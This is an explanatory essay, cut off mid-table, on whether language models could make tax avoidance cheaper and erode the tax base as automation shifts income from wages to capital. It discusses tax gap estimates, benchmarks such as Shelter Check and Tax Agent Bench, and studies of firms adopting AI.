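# AI-assisted tax avoidance and the tax base for redistribution after automation

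## The argument and its terms

Tax avoidance means arranging one's affairs to owe less tax in a way that is lawful, or at least legally arguable. Tax evasion means illegally paying less than one owes, for example by hiding income. Tax planning is the work of finding and carrying out ways to owe less, and it ranges from using ordinary reliefs, such as those for pension contributions, to schemes that lawyers build for a single client. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do some of this work. They can read a statute, compare ways to structure a sale and draft the documents, for much less than a professional would charge. Tax authorities also use AI, including to choose which returns to examine.

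AI may help taxpayers owe less and officials collect more, and it is not obvious which effect is larger. Automation makes this question important beyond the tax profession. Governments pay for pensions, health care and cash transfers largely with taxes on work. If machines take over much of that work, more of a country's income will reach people as profits and capital gains (the rise in an asset's value between purchase and sale), and governments will have to raise more of their revenue from those sources.

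### A scheme that would lose in court

The Tax Foundation, an American think tank, draws the usual distinction between tax avoidance, which is legal, and tax evasion, which is illegal and must be deliberate. Someone who underpays through an honest mistake still owes the money but has not evaded tax. The distinction is hard to apply when nobody can be sure whether an arrangement is legal until a judge rules on it.

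Suppose the owner of a design firm is about to pay herself a bonus of $1 million, on which she would owe income tax at 40 percent. Her adviser instead has the firm issue her a special class of shares and buy them back six months later for $1 million. She reports the money as a capital gain, pays 20 percent, and saves $200,000. Her tax return discloses each step. In an opinion letter based on the wording of the statute and one old case, the adviser estimates her chance of winning in court at about 40 percent. Her country penalizes only tax positions that have no serious legal argument behind them. If the tax authority never challenges her return, she keeps the $200,000. If it takes her to court, she will probably lose and have to pay the $200,000 with interest, but no penalty. Whether the arrangement is worth trying depends on the odds of a challenge and the adviser's fee.

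The adviser engaged in tax planning and the owner in avoidance, since her position was arguable and she was open about it. If she had left the $1 million off her return, it would have been evasion. But if a court would have ruled against her, the avoidance was not *lawful*, because she owed the tax all along. The opinion letter was useful even though its conclusion was probably wrong, because it showed that a serious argument existed. A language model can draft such a letter.

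### The tax gap

The tax gap is the official estimate of tax that people and companies legally owe but do not pay on time. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS, 2024) projected a gross gap of $696 billion for tax year 2022, with taxpayers voluntarily paying about 85 percent of their tax on time. Of the gap, $539 billion was tax understated on returns filed on time, $94 billion was tax reported but not paid on time, and $63 billion was tax owed by people who did not file on time. The IRS expected to collect $90 billion through enforcement and late payments, leaving a net gap of $606 billion.

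These are still the latest American figures because the IRS has delayed the update due in the fall of 2025. In *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, Barry Johnson, the agency's former chief data and analytics officer, complained about the delay.

*Tax gaps* (2026), from the UK tax authority HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), gives a provisional gap of £59.2 billion for 2024–25, or 6.4 percent of the tax due. The nearest American equivalent is the net gap, at about 13 percent of tax owed. The two percentages do not directly compare how honest taxpayers are, because the British figure covers value-added tax and excise duties, while the American one is mainly about federal taxes on income and employment.

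Neither figure measures lawful avoidance, because the gap is tax owed minus tax paid, and someone who avoids tax lawfully does not owe it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, makes this exclusion explicit in *Tax Gap* (2024), but it lists abusive tax shelters as noncompliance that belongs in the gap. The design-firm owner's $200,000 therefore belongs in the American gap only if she would have lost in court, although her conduct and paperwork are the same either way.

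Britain draws the line in a slightly different place. HMRC's *Background quality report* (2025) defines the tax people should pay as what they would pay if they followed both the letter of the law and HMRC's reading of what Parliament intended. HMRC can therefore count a scheme in the tax gap because it breaks the spirit of the law, even where the wording seems to permit it. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2025) put avoidance of this kind at £0.7 billion in 2023–24, about 1 percent of the gap, with another 12 percent under "legal interpretation", a separate heading for disagreements about what the law means. The campaign group TaxWatch pointed out in 2021 that HMRC's avoidance figure leaves out ordinary tax planning and profit shifting, the practice of booking profits in low-tax countries when the activity or sales behind them are elsewhere. The £0.7 billion is therefore not the full cost of tax avoidance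 to Britain.

So AI-assisted avoidance could succeed on a large scale without widening the tax gap. If AI showed evaders how to reach the same tax bill lawfully, the gap would shrink, but the government would collect no extra revenue.

The underreporting part of the American projection for 2022 also cannot reveal a change in taxpayers' behavior, whether AI or anything else causes it, because it assumes that behavior stays constant. According to IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024), statisticians took compliance rates from earlier audits, mostly for 2014–16 but as far back as 2005–11 for the largest corporations, and applied them to newer returns. British officials do use newer audit results, but they revise their estimates heavily. Their estimate for 2022–23 began at 4.8 percent, rose to 5.7 a year later and stands at 6.6 in HMRC's *Tax Gap 2024-25 estimated at 6.4%* (2026).

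The gap does not measure evasion either. HMRC attributes 35 percent of the British gap for 2024–25 to failure to take reasonable care, 16 percent to error and only 12 percent to evasion. The IRS lacks the data to separate willful from accidental underpayment. GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) used simulation to estimate the willful part, adding activity that people hide from the government. Its estimate is very uncertain, ranging from $116 billion to $304 billion a year.

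### Enforcement capacity and the tax base

Enforcement capacity is a tax authority's ability to detect, contest and collect unpaid tax, given its data, staff, tools and legal powers. An authority can fail at any of the three, although discussion of AI focuses mostly on detection.

Underreported tax is hard to detect even in an audit. Random audits for 2014–16 pointed to $145 billion a year of tax missing through individual underreporting. IRS statisticians then compared examiners who had audited similar returns, estimated what a hypothetical best examiner would have found, and raised the figure to $278 billion. GAO notes that, on this estimate, auditors miss nearly half of the underreported tax, though IRS officials told GAO they do not know whether the adjustment is too large or too small. Taxpayers also contest what auditors do find, and the IRS cautions that the final bill may be lower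 than the examiner recommended, particularly for large corporations and people with higher incomes. The IRS expects to collect $90 billion of the missing tax for 2022, about an eighth of the gross tax gap.

The tax base is the income, spending or wealth to which a tax applies. A government can raise more revenue by increasing the rate or widening the base. Avoidance and evasion reduce revenue by keeping part of the base, called the leakage, from being taxed. The tax gap covers only some of the leakage because it excludes lawful avoidance.

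### Why wages are easy to tax

An American employer deducts income tax from each paycheck and sends it to the government, which is called withholding. After the end of the year, the employer also reports the worker's total wages to her and to the IRS, which is called third-party reporting. A worker who understates her wages on her return contradicts a document the IRS already has, and she has already paid most of the tax. When income is subject to neither withholding nor third-party reporting, the IRS has to rely on what the taxpayer reports unless it audits her.

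The difference this makes is very large. GAO gives these IRS estimates for individual income in 2014–16:

| What the IRS receives from third parties | Share of income misreported | Tax lost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial reporting, plus withholding | 1% | $7 billion |
| Substantial reporting, no withholding | 6% | $15 billion |
| Some reporting | 15% | $43 billion |
| Little or no reporting | 55% | $126 billion |

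Wages and salaries are in the top row. The Congressional Research Service (2023) places farm income, sole proprietors' income, rents and royalties in the bottom row.

Dollars that stop being wages would not all move from the 1 percent row to the 55 percent row, as people who worry about automation sometimes imply when they quote the two figures together. The 55 percent row mostly covers plumbers, landlords and other people who run small businesses. Capital gains seem to belong in the 15 percent row, because GAO's separate figures for tax lost on capital gains ($18 billion) and on income from partnerships, closely related companies, estates and trusts ($25 billion) add up to exactly the $43 billion shown there. The tax lost on dividends was only about $1 billion. For the IRS, income from shares in a listed company is not much harder to track than wages.

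HMRC estimates that 18.1 percent of British corporation tax goes unpaid, against 4.0 percent of income tax, National Insurance (the British payroll tax) and capital gains tax taken together. Corporation tax makes up 35 percent of all unpaid British tax. Small businesses account for 62 percent of all unpaid tax, and about half of their share is corporation tax, which is roughly 31 of those 35 percentage points. Most unpaid corporation tax is therefore owed by small firms, whereas the companies likely to earn the profits of automation are probably not small.

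All these figures measure misreporting, but a person can report her income accurately and still have legally avoided most of the tax through planning. An investor usually owes no tax on a gain until she sells, and she chooses when to sell. The owner of a company can leave profits inside it instead of paying herself a dividend. A salaried nurse has no comparable choices about when her income arrives or what to call it. People who say that capital income is easier to plan around mainly mean this freedom over timing and labels, which official misreporting rates do not capture.

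### The argument

The case for worry has four premises and a conclusion.

1. AI cuts the cost of finding and using ways to pay less tax.
2. Enforcement capacity does not grow as fast.
3. Automation moves income from wages to profits and capital gains, which are easier to plan around.
4. Demand for transfers rises at the same time.
5. Therefore revenue falls short when it is most needed.

Premises 3 and 4 can create a problem even without premises 1 and 2. *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood 2026) argues for them without relying on cheaper avoidance. Payroll taxes bring in about 36 percent of US federal revenue and the individual income tax about 49 percent. Only around a fifth of that income tax falls on business and investment income. The rest comes mostly from wages and retirement income, so roughly three quarters of federal revenue traces back to labor. As AI reduces the demand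 for some jobs, Korinek and Lockwood expect payroll taxes to fall as a share of the economy just as the need for retraining and transition support grows. Premises 1 and 2 make this worse, because the government would be turning to profits and capital gains just when sheltering them had become cheap.

Premise 1 would be doubtful if language models, given real tax law, mostly produced schemes that experts can see will fail, or only repeated what any adviser already knows. It would also be weaker if the cost of advice isn't what keeps people from avoiding more tax. Rich families and multinationals already pay for excellent planning, so cheaper advice may change little for them. The premise also depends on people using the schemes that models find, and somebody still has to set up the company, move the assets and sign the return.

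The second premise compares two rates of growth, so it is hard to refute with a single number. HMRC reported a record £48 billion from its compliance work in 2024–25, yet its estimate of the tax gap rose from 6.0 to 6.4 percent in the same year. Better evidence against the premise would be a tax authority that, after adopting AI, found and collected more tax per hour of staff time than in similar cases handled without it, and kept doing so as claims multiplied. Legislation can also increase a tax authority's capacity. Congress has required third parties to report dealings in digital assets such as cryptocurrency, which gives the IRS new data whether or not it uses AI.

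Premise 3 combines two claims, and either could be false. The first is that the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers, will fall. If it held steady through several years of heavy AI use, there would be little shift in income to worry about. The second is that the income replacing wages is easier to shelter from tax. Evidence against this would include data showing that owners of capital pay close to the statutory rate even after tax planning, or signs that minimum taxes on large companies remain effective.

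Premise 4 would be less plausible if displaced workers quickly found other jobs at similar pay, or if automation made public services so much cheaper that governments could do more with the same money. A rise in unemployment benefit claims during an ordinary recession would not be evidence for the premise, since claims rise in every recession.

All four premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because it depends on the amounts involved. If automation makes the economy much larger, a tax that many people avoid may still raise more than a well-enforced tax would in a smaller economy. Governments may also change what they tax before the shortfall arrives. AI could also help taxpayers who make mistakes, as well as those who set out to avoid tax. Carelessness and error account for about half of the British tax gap, and software that got returns right the first time would recover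 some of that money without an audit.

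## Whether AI can find new ways to avoid tax

A chatbot can explain pension reliefs to anyone who asks, so premise 1 is hard to dispute for ordinary tax planning. Sophisticated schemes are a better test because they combine provisions that nobody drafted to work together, and a single wrong step can leave the client with the full tax bill. If language models could design these schemes reliably, many more taxpayers could afford planning that mainly rich families and multinationals buy today.

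*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) introduces Shelter Check, a dataset of 36 past American tax schemes, and uses it to test how well language models can judge a scheme, supply a missing step or devise a scheme from scratch.

### Thirty-six known schemes

Twenty-nine of the schemes come from the IRS's public register of "listed transactions", which the agency considers abusive. Four come from court cases, two from flaws in the wording of the 2017 tax act and one from an IRS news release. The IRS keeps its descriptions vague to avoid publishing instructions, so a tax expert had to reconstruct the steps. This took at least nine hours per scheme, and many tax specialists charge over $1,000 an hour. The researchers left out schemes that rely on a doubtful valuation of an asset, because these exploit uncertainty about a price and have little to do with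 legal wording.

In one of the 36 schemes, a foreigner owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20, and an American taxpayer wants to report the $80 loss as his own. The scheme's file contains extracts from the relevant law, the background facts and two goals. The American must get the loss, and the foreigner must keep property rights worth as much as the asset. The file then lists five steps. In one, the foreigner puts the asset into a trust, and in a later one, the American gets sole power to take the contents of a subtrust for himself. A numbered legal analysis explains why the steps arguably achieve the goals, beginning with the rule that lets the trust treat the asset as having cost $100.

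Each file also has a replacement step that makes the scheme fail. In this example, the foreigner instead of the American receives the power over the subtrust, so the American has no loss to report.

In 21 of the schemes, taxpayers use the wording of the law to escape a tax entirely. Ten schemes postpone tax, and five move income to someone who pays less tax.

### Judging whether a scheme works

The researchers tested three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5), which work through a problem before answering. For comparison, they also tested Meta's Llama 3.3, which answers directly. They asked whether each scheme was "viable", meaning that it had a reasonable basis in the law, and whether it was "correct", meaning that the law actually gives the claimed result. In the United States, a taxpayer who discloses a scheme with a reasonable basis can often avoid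 penalties even if she loses. The design-firm owner with a 40 percent chance in court had a viable position that was probably not correct.

These are the results when the models saw the law, the facts and the steps, but not the expert's analysis:

| Model | Real schemes called viable (of 36) | Real schemes called correct (of 36) | Broken schemes called viable (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 | 26 | 12 |
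| Claude 4 | 35 | 22 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 34 | 31 | 14 |
| Llama 3.3 | 36 | 26 | 31 |

The scores in the first column are less impressive when compared with those in the last, because a model that approved everything would score 36 in both. Llama came close to that. An expert would have approved none of the broken schemes, but Claude 4 approved more than half. While preparing the test, the researchers noticed that models would assume facts they had not been given if those facts would rescue a scheme.

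A higher number in the middle column is not clearly better, because the IRS regards most of these schemes as abusive and many would presumably have lost in court. The answers also depended on what else was in the prompt. When the researchers included the expert's analysis, Claude 4 called 33 schemes correct instead of 22, while Gemini called 27 correct instead of 31.

On the stricter question of whether the broken schemes were correct, all three reasoning models accepted 0 out of 36. The researchers had kept rewriting the broken steps, and ruling out convenient assumptions, until all three models rejected every one, so this result is not evidence of skill. They did not tune the steps against the viability question, so the 12, 20 and 14 in the table are more informative. Those figures may still overstate the models' ability, because the rewriting had made the flaws easier to see.

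### Filling in a step and starting from scratch

For the next test, the researchers removed one step at a time from 34 of the schemes, creating 144 gaps, and asked the models to fill each one. At best, the models got full marks on slightly more than half of the gaps. The researchers were surprised that the scores were not higher, because the public descriptions of these schemes were almost certainly in the models' training data. Apparently the models had not memorized how the schemes worked, perhaps because the descriptions were vague.

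The researchers had earlier tested whether o1-preview and Claude 3.5, which were among the best public models in 2024, could invent tax strategies. They gave each model the law, background facts and goals for all 36 schemes, but none of the steps. A tax expert scored the 72 proposals from 0 to 3. A 3 meant that the proposal worked under the law supplied, met the goals and made commercial sense, even if it differed from the original scheme. o1-preview produced 11 fully working strategies and Claude 3.5 produced 7.

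This task was easier than real planning in one respect, because an expert had already picked out the few passages needed from the hundreds of thousands of pages of American tax law, for a scheme that was known to exist. A planner working for a new client has to find the relevant passages without knowing whether a scheme exists. But the models had only one attempt at each scheme and couldn't look anything up. With ten attempts at each, they might have found a working strategy for many more of the 36, provided that someone could tell which attempt worked.

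Models were poor at judging the proposals. When o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 marked a sample using the expert's criteria, their marks correlated with the expert's at 0.48, 0.30 and 0.48, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Claude 4 never gave a zero and marked half of the proposals higher than the expert did. o1 did much better at marking single steps, and its marks on a trial batch correlated with a human expert's at 0.89. A whole tax scheme is harder to mark because its steps affect one another and because a good scheme may not resemble anything in the answer key.

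### A new scheme from old parts

One of o1-preview's 11 working strategies seems to be new. It combines a common trust fund, which is a pool of money that a bank invests for several trust clients, with a straddle, which is a pair of financial bets where one gains whatever the other loses. A straddle makes almost no money overall, but its owner can choose when to close each half, and so when the loss and the gain count for tax.

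With invented figures, the scheme would go like this:

1. The taxpayer holds 90 percent of the fund, and other participants hold the rest. The fund enters into a straddle, and one half falls by $1 million while the other rises by $1 million.
2. The fund closes the losing half. The taxpayer's share of the loss is $900,000.
3. The other participants put in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share of the fund to 10 percent.
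4. In a later accounting period of the same tax year, the fund closes the winning half. The taxpayer's share of the gain is $100,000.

The fund has broken even on the straddle, but the taxpayer reports a net loss of $800,000, which he can set against other gains. The other participants report a net gain of $800,000, so they would presumably have to be people or institutions that pay little tax. Congress has a rule against taking the loss on a straddle while leaving the gain untaxed. The scheme gets around this rule by closing both halves in the same tax year.

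Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents for the scheme and found nothing like it. They concede that o1-preview's training data might have included a private planning document describing it, but think this unlikely because advisers guard such documents closely. However, the prompt gave the model a good deal of help. It was based on a known scheme that also used common trust funds and straddles, so o1-preview found a new way to combine parts that an expert had already laid out.

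In an extract from their *Tax Notes* article, in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, the researchers judge the scheme "probably a loser in court" and say taxpayers would likely have to report it to the IRS. They see little danger to the Treasury from this scheme, but describe it as a wake-up call about the risk that AI poses to revenue.

This scheme received the top mark, a 3, so their verdict shows that a 3 does not mean a strategy would survive in court. The expert assessed each proposal against the extracts in its prompt, but a court can also consider the rest of the law. The 11 and the 7 are therefore better understood as counts of arguable schemes.

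The paper overstates how much money is at stake. It opens with the claim that tax-minimization schemes cost the US government over $600 billion a year, citing the IRS projection of the tax gap for 2022. Most of that gap does not come from such schemes, and it excludes lawful avoidance.

### Searching law written as code

A language model proposes a scheme after reading the law, without systematically trying the alternatives. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) instead translated about a dozen legal provisions into computer code and had a program explore the corporate structures those provisions allowed.

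The program starts with an American company that owns a patent. At each turn it can set up a subsidiary in another country, license the patent to another company in the group, or transfer the patent outright, which it may do only once. The coded rules determine which moves are legal and how each country taxes the result. Where more than one relief applies, the program takes the largest. The group can earn $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. It has no customers in Bermuda, which is included only as a tax haven.

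The researchers then compared the structures that sold in all four countries. These had identical sales, so under a neutral tax system they should have kept about the same profit after tax, but some groups kept much more than others. In the most profitable group, two Dutch provisions on dealings with low-tax jurisdictions appeared nearly three times per structure, compared with 0.6 times or less in the other groups. This pointed to a loophole but did not show how the scheme worked.

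A second program therefore looked for rules that separated the most profitable structures from the rest. It found a structure in which an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to the companies making the sales. Royalties pass back along the same chain, and the profit ends up where it is taxed little. This is the core of the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which multinationals used from about 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

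Recovering a famous scheme is easier than finding an unknown one. The researchers knew which scheme they were looking for when they chose what to translate into code, and the program could make only the moves they had coded. It could not have found o1-preview's scheme, because they had not coded anything about common trust funds. The method's great advantage is that every structure it produces obeys the coded rules, so there is no need to rely on a model that tends to agree to judge whether the steps follow. The code may still not match the law, and two lawyers might code an ambiguous provision differently.

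The main obstacle is the cost of translation. Fratrič and colleagues hoped language models could do the translation, and tested them on short plain-English conditions, such as that a company is based in Ireland but not managed from there. Even the larger models were not reliable enough. The researchers call this the main bottleneck in making tax planning available to people with limited resources.

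Translation has since advanced, at least for simpler law. DAPLab's *TaxLab*, a project at Columbia University, has 3,142 coded rules covering 63 issues in the American individual income tax, and an accountant checked every rule against its legal source. But these rules only calculate the entries on a tax return, without describing the steps a taxpayer could take to change them, such as creating a trust. Half of the schemes in Shelter Check also depend on partnership, corporate or international tax law. Coding those areas would be a much larger job, and an expert would still have to check the result.

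### Newer models on tax work

The models in the Shelter Check experiments were already old when Blair-Stanek and colleagues published their paper in conference proceedings in March 2026. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the full tests on newer models because the team released only five of the 36 schemes, to keep the rest out of training data and away from tax planners. It did give the whole set to IRS researchers. Other tests from 2026 measure how well newer models handle the research and calculation that tax planning requires, but not whether they can find new schemes.

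Vals AI's *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) is the test closest to a tax planner's daily work. It has 193 questions, mostly on American corporate tax, and models can search the web, look up statutes and read official documents before answering. Tax professionals wrote a checklist for each question, averaging about 24 items, and an answer scores zero if it misses any item marked essential. Of the 18 models Vals AI tested, Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with an average score of 77.6 percent. It satisfied every item on 49 percent of the questions, a share no other model exceeded.

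The prices matter as much as the scores. Fable 5.1 cost about $13 and took 29 minutes per question, while Muse Spark 1.3 scored 71.9 percent and took eight minutes and 32 cents per question. A specialist who charges $1,000 an hour would work for less than a minute for $13. If she can correct a good draft faster than she could write one, premise 1 is already true of tax research, even though half of the best model's answers are incomplete.

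A language model did the grading, so the scores should be treated with some caution. Such models marked whole schemes poorly in Shelter Check, although grading against an expert's detailed checklist is easier. Scores were lowest where planners most need help, on questions about disputes and precedents, which include deciding which rules and rulings apply. The best score on these was 71 percent, compared with 88 percent on working out figures and due dates. On Vals AI's *TaxEval v2* (2026), a separate question-answering test, the leading model reached 80 percent in September.

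Models have also become better at preparing tax returns. In July 2025, the best model in *TaxCalcBench* (2025) calculated fewer than a third of 51 simplified American returns correctly, even though it was given all the necessary information. In DAPLab's newer test of nine models on 55 invented returns, Claude Opus 5.5 got every checked entry right on 64 percent of them. The newer test was harder in one way, because the models had to notice missing facts and ask a simulated taxpayer for them. The tests differ too much to say exactly how much the models have improved.

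Less evidence comes from outside the United States. *TaxPraBen* (2026) tested models on Chinese tax practice and found that all struggled with tasks that required reasoning. *SteuerLLM* (2026) tested models on German university tax law exams and found that specialized training mattered more than model size. An advisory firm with a large archive of its own opinions might therefore be able to build a useful planning tool without the largest models.

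### Firms that use AI

If AI already helps companies avoid tax, the companies that use it most should pay less. Liu and Wang, in *Two Birds with One Stone*, tested this on 4,144 listed Chinese firms from 2007 to 2023. They measured AI use by counting 73 AI-related keywords in annual reports, and tax avoidance by the gap between a firm's statutory tax rate and the rate it paid. An increase of one standard deviation in the AI measure was associated with a 0.43 percentage point increase in the gap, which averaged just under 2 points. The increase was larger among small firms and in regions with lax tax enforcement.

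Liu and Wang describe this as causal evidence that AI adoption increases tax avoidance, but their explanations give little support to the idea that AI designs schemes. Firms that invest in AI spend more on research and development, and China lets them deduct 150 to 200 percent of qualifying research costs. A firm that buys AI systems, does more research and claims the relief will show a wider gap even if its tax department has never used AI. Their other explanation is that AI is expensive, which gives firms a reason to save cash on tax. Measuring adoption by counting keywords also gives higher scores to firms that talk more about AI, regardless of how they use it.

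*The use of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, by Krupa and colleagues, studied American firms outside the technology sector from 2010 to 2018. Firms that invested more in staff with AI skills did better at combining tax planning with business decisions, especially if they were complex. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, puts the effect at 0.70 percentage points of "tax effectiveness" for each standard deviation increase in AI-skilled staff. The improvement had mundane causes, namely better internal information and better management of capital. For example, a company that can forecast where it will sell its products can make a better decision about where to build a factory, taking taxes into account.

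Robots seem to have the opposite effect. Zhu, Ling and colleagues found in *Governance Effects of Intelligent Manufacturing* that listed Chinese firms avoided less tax as they installed more industrial robots. They suggest that robots make firms more efficient, so the firms gain less from avoidance, and also make their affairs easier for outsiders to see. These results may differ from Liu and Wang's only because robot installations and keywords measure different things.

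These studies show that information technology can raise or lower the tax companies pay. But the American data end four years before ChatGPT appeared, and Liu and Wang's data end about a year after, so the studies provide almost no evidence about tax schemes designed with the help of language models.

### Checking the schemes

By 2024 a model could produce schemes at almost no cost, but finding out which ones worked was expensive. Of the 72 proposals from o1-preview and Claude 3.5, 18 got the top mark. On deliberately broken schemes, o3 wrongly approved a third. If it had screened the 72 proposals, approving all 18 good ones and a third of the other 54, it would have passed 36, half of them good. With Claude 4's error rate, 48 would have passed, fewer than two in five of them good. An expert would still have had to read every proposal that passed.

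AI-written code is easier to check than an AI-designed tax scheme, because programmers can run the code and see whether it fails. A tax scheme gets a real test only if the tax authority challenges it and a court rules, perhaps years after the taxpayer filed her return. Tax law translated into code would provide a different, quicker test, but only for the parts translated correctly.

Models can find more contradictions in the facts of a tax case when they check for them as a separate task. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) inserted contradictions into simple tax cases, such as stating both that a couple files jointly and that they file separately. When asked for the tax due, the four models that were most accurate on ordinary cases usually gave the same answer as before, without warning of the contradiction. When asked only whether the facts were complete and consistent,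 the same models flagged 75 to 83 percent of the contradictions. Adding this question reduced accuracy only slightly.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a checker, but elaborate schemes rarely fail because two sentences flatly contradict each other. The models did worst on cases that mentioned a child and also stated that the taxpayer had no dependents, flagging between 30 and 59 percent of them. Whether those facts conflict depends on legal tests of age and support, and Sadowski and Chudziak note that declining to call them a contradiction was sometimes right. Whether a scheme works usually depends on legal questions of this sort. The checkers could also be too strict, and across all six models in the study, they reported missing facts in 80 percent of the unaltered cases. Claude 4 had made the opposite mistake on the broken schemes, assuming whatever facts it needed.

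Checking is probably still the bottleneck for a scheme that has to win in court. The best model on the Vals AI test leaves something out of half its answers, and an adviser needs to know which answers are incomplete before signing an opinion letter. Rerunning the Shelter Check tests on late-2026 models would be the best way to find out how much has changed.

The bottleneck matters less for a scheme that only has to be arguable. A model that tends to agree with whatever it reads is bad at judging schemes, but it may be good at writing the case for one side, which is much of what an opinion letter contains. Once an expert has approved a scheme, an adviser can sell it to hundreds of clients and divide the cost of checking among them. A taxpayer who files her own return can skip the check, and she will then find out that her scheme was bad only if the tax authority looks at it.

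## Complex rules and what happens when claims become cheap

Many taxpayers pay more than they need to because they miss a relief or decide that claiming it is too much trouble. If AI made reliefs much easier to find and claim, revenue would fall even without new loopholes. The loss would not appear in the tax gap, which leaves out lawful avoidance.

### What it costs to comply

Compliance cost is the time and money taxpayers spend meeting their tax obligations. The IRS counts the hours people spend keeping records, learning the rules, planning and filling in forms, plus what they pay for software, accountants and postage. As the Tax Foundation explains, the IRS leaves out the tax itself and anything people lose by choosing the wrong deduction or missing a credit.

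*The Hidden Cost of the Tax Code* (Brady, 2026) adds up the IRS's time estimates for all federal tax forms and gets 6.93 billion hours for the 2025 tax year. At $46.15 an hour, the average worker's pay with benefits, that time is worth $320 billion. Direct spending of $157 billion brings the total to $477 billion. The average individual return takes about 12 hours and costs $290. The Tax Foundation's 2025 estimate was higher, at $536 billion for 7.1 billion hours, mainly because it valued the hours spent on business forms at an accountant's rate of $58.45.

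These totals are rough. Nearly a third of Brady's hours come from one form, on which brokers report their clients' sales of shares and other assets. The IRS figures imply half an hour of work for each of 4.36 billion forms, although brokers' computers presumably produce most of them. But the IRS has no estimate of direct spending for many forms, and its database lists those costs as zero. The total has fallen from 7.93 billion hours in 2023, but Brady attributes much of the decline to changes in the IRS's models, so the decline is not evidence that AI is already saving people time.

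The National Audit Office's *The administrative cost of the tax system* (2025) cites HMRC's estimate that businesses in Britain spend £15.4 billion a year on tax compliance. Of this, £6.6 billion goes to accountants and other agents, according to *Business tax compliance costs £15 billion a year* (2025), a summary by the accountancy firm Sopherco. AI could most directly replace the work this £6.6 billion pays for.

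### Refunds that firms never claim

A company can usually set a loss against its profits in other years. Until the 2017 tax act, American companies could carry a loss back and get an immediate refund of tax they had already paid, or carry it forward to reduce their future tax. Suppose a company loses $100 after two profitable years, and the tax rate is 35 percent. Carrying the loss back gets it $35 now. If it carries the loss forward and takes two years to earn enough profit, the $35 is worth only $30.60 today, at a discount rate of 7 percent a year. The company may get nothing if it fails before earning that profit.

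*The Costs of Corporate Tax Complexity* (Zwick, 2021) used the tax returns of all American corporations from 1998 to 2011 to measure how many took the refund. Companies could have claimed at least $1,000 in 1.2 million cases, but they made a claim in only 37 percent of them. They collected $187 billion of the $357 billion available. Making a claim cost most small and medium-sized firms between $40 and $3,000, while the median refund was about $5,700.

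Zwick followed firms with losses in 1998–2002 for ten years to check whether companies might have had good reason to wait, and found that the refund would have been worth more than waiting in 79 percent of cases. Many companies do not seem to have made a choice, since only 30 percent of those that failed to claim the refund had ticked the box on the tax return for giving it up.

Zwick then compared 62,431 firms before and after they changed tax preparer. Certified public accountants were 6.8 percentage points more likely than preparers with no professional license to claim the refund for a client. A firm might hire a better preparer because its managers have become more eager to save tax, so Zwick also looked at firms whose old preparer had died or moved away, and found similar results.

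Better advice therefore increases claims, which supports premise 1 for small firms. But most of the unclaimed money belonged to firms that already had plenty of advice. Zwick's figures by firm size imply that the largest 2 percent of firms left about $145 billion unclaimed, compared with about $20 billion for the rest. Among the largest firms, a more sophisticated preparer made no difference. Zwick offers tentative evidence that other tax rules made the refund less attractive to these firms and that they worried about the cost of an audit. AI could work out how the rules interact, but it would not remove the risk of an audit.

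The Treasury saved only part of the $170 billion that firms left unclaimed, because firms that passed up the refund later used about three quarters of their losses, on average, within ten years. Full take-up would mostly have made the government pay sooner.

Congress restored carrybacks in 2020, during the pandemic, and its forecasters expected about $80 billion in refunds. The Tax Foundation noted that corporate refunds rose by only about $5 billion in the fiscal year that ended that September. Firms' failure to claim cannot fully explain the shortfall, because the IRS also had a growing backlog of mail.

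### Deductions that people give up

Americans can subtract a fixed amount from their income, called the standard deduction, or they can "itemize" by listing and subtracting what they spent on things like mortgage interest and charitable gifts. If itemizing took no effort, everyone whose deductible expenses exceeded the standard deduction would do it. Benzarti (2017), in *How Taxing Is Tax Filing?*, found that surprisingly few people itemized when their expenses exceeded it only slightly.

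To check whether that shortage was a coincidence, Benzarti looked at what happened when Congress raised the standard deduction in 1988. For married couples it rose from $3,760 to $5,000, and the shortage moved up with it. Some couples who used to itemize had evidently switched to the standard deduction even though their itemized deductions were still worth more.

Benzarti used the size of the shortage to estimate how much extra tax people were willing to pay to avoid itemizing. The average ranged from $175 for single people in the 15 percent bracket to $591 for couples in the 28 percent bracket, in 2016 dollars. The IRS estimates that itemizing takes about four and a half hours, so those couples were in effect paying about $130 an hour to avoid it. People with higher incomes paid more to avoid itemizing, even within the same bracket.

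Benzarti surveyed 195 people in a wealthy part of Los Angeles and found that they greatly overestimated the chance of an audit, but that their fear of one could account for at most a quarter of the $591. He also found that people who filed close to the deadline gave up more, which suggests that procrastination plays a part.

Benzarti extended his estimate to other forms and put the total cost of filing federal income taxes at over $200 billion a year, or about 1.2 percent of GDP. To get this total, he assumed that people dislike an hour spent on one form as much as an hour spent on any other. Brady's figure for individual returns in 2025 is $140 billion.

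Benzarti's result on electronic filing is the most relevant to AI. People who filed electronically gave up only slightly less than people who filed on paper. His explanation is that the main burden is keeping records, which software does not do. A chatbot that answers questions about deductions would have the same limitation. An AI agent with access to a person's bank account and email could also find the receipts, and might make a much bigger difference.

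Few Americans still face this choice. The 2017 tax act nearly doubled the standard deduction, and more than 90 percent of taxpayers now use it. But any tax relief that requires records creates the same problem.

### When claiming becomes cheap

Suppose a tax relief is worth $1,000 to each of 10 million people, and claiming it costs $200 in time and fees. Four million of them claim it. An AI assistant then cuts the cost of a claim to $20, and another four million claim it.

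| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
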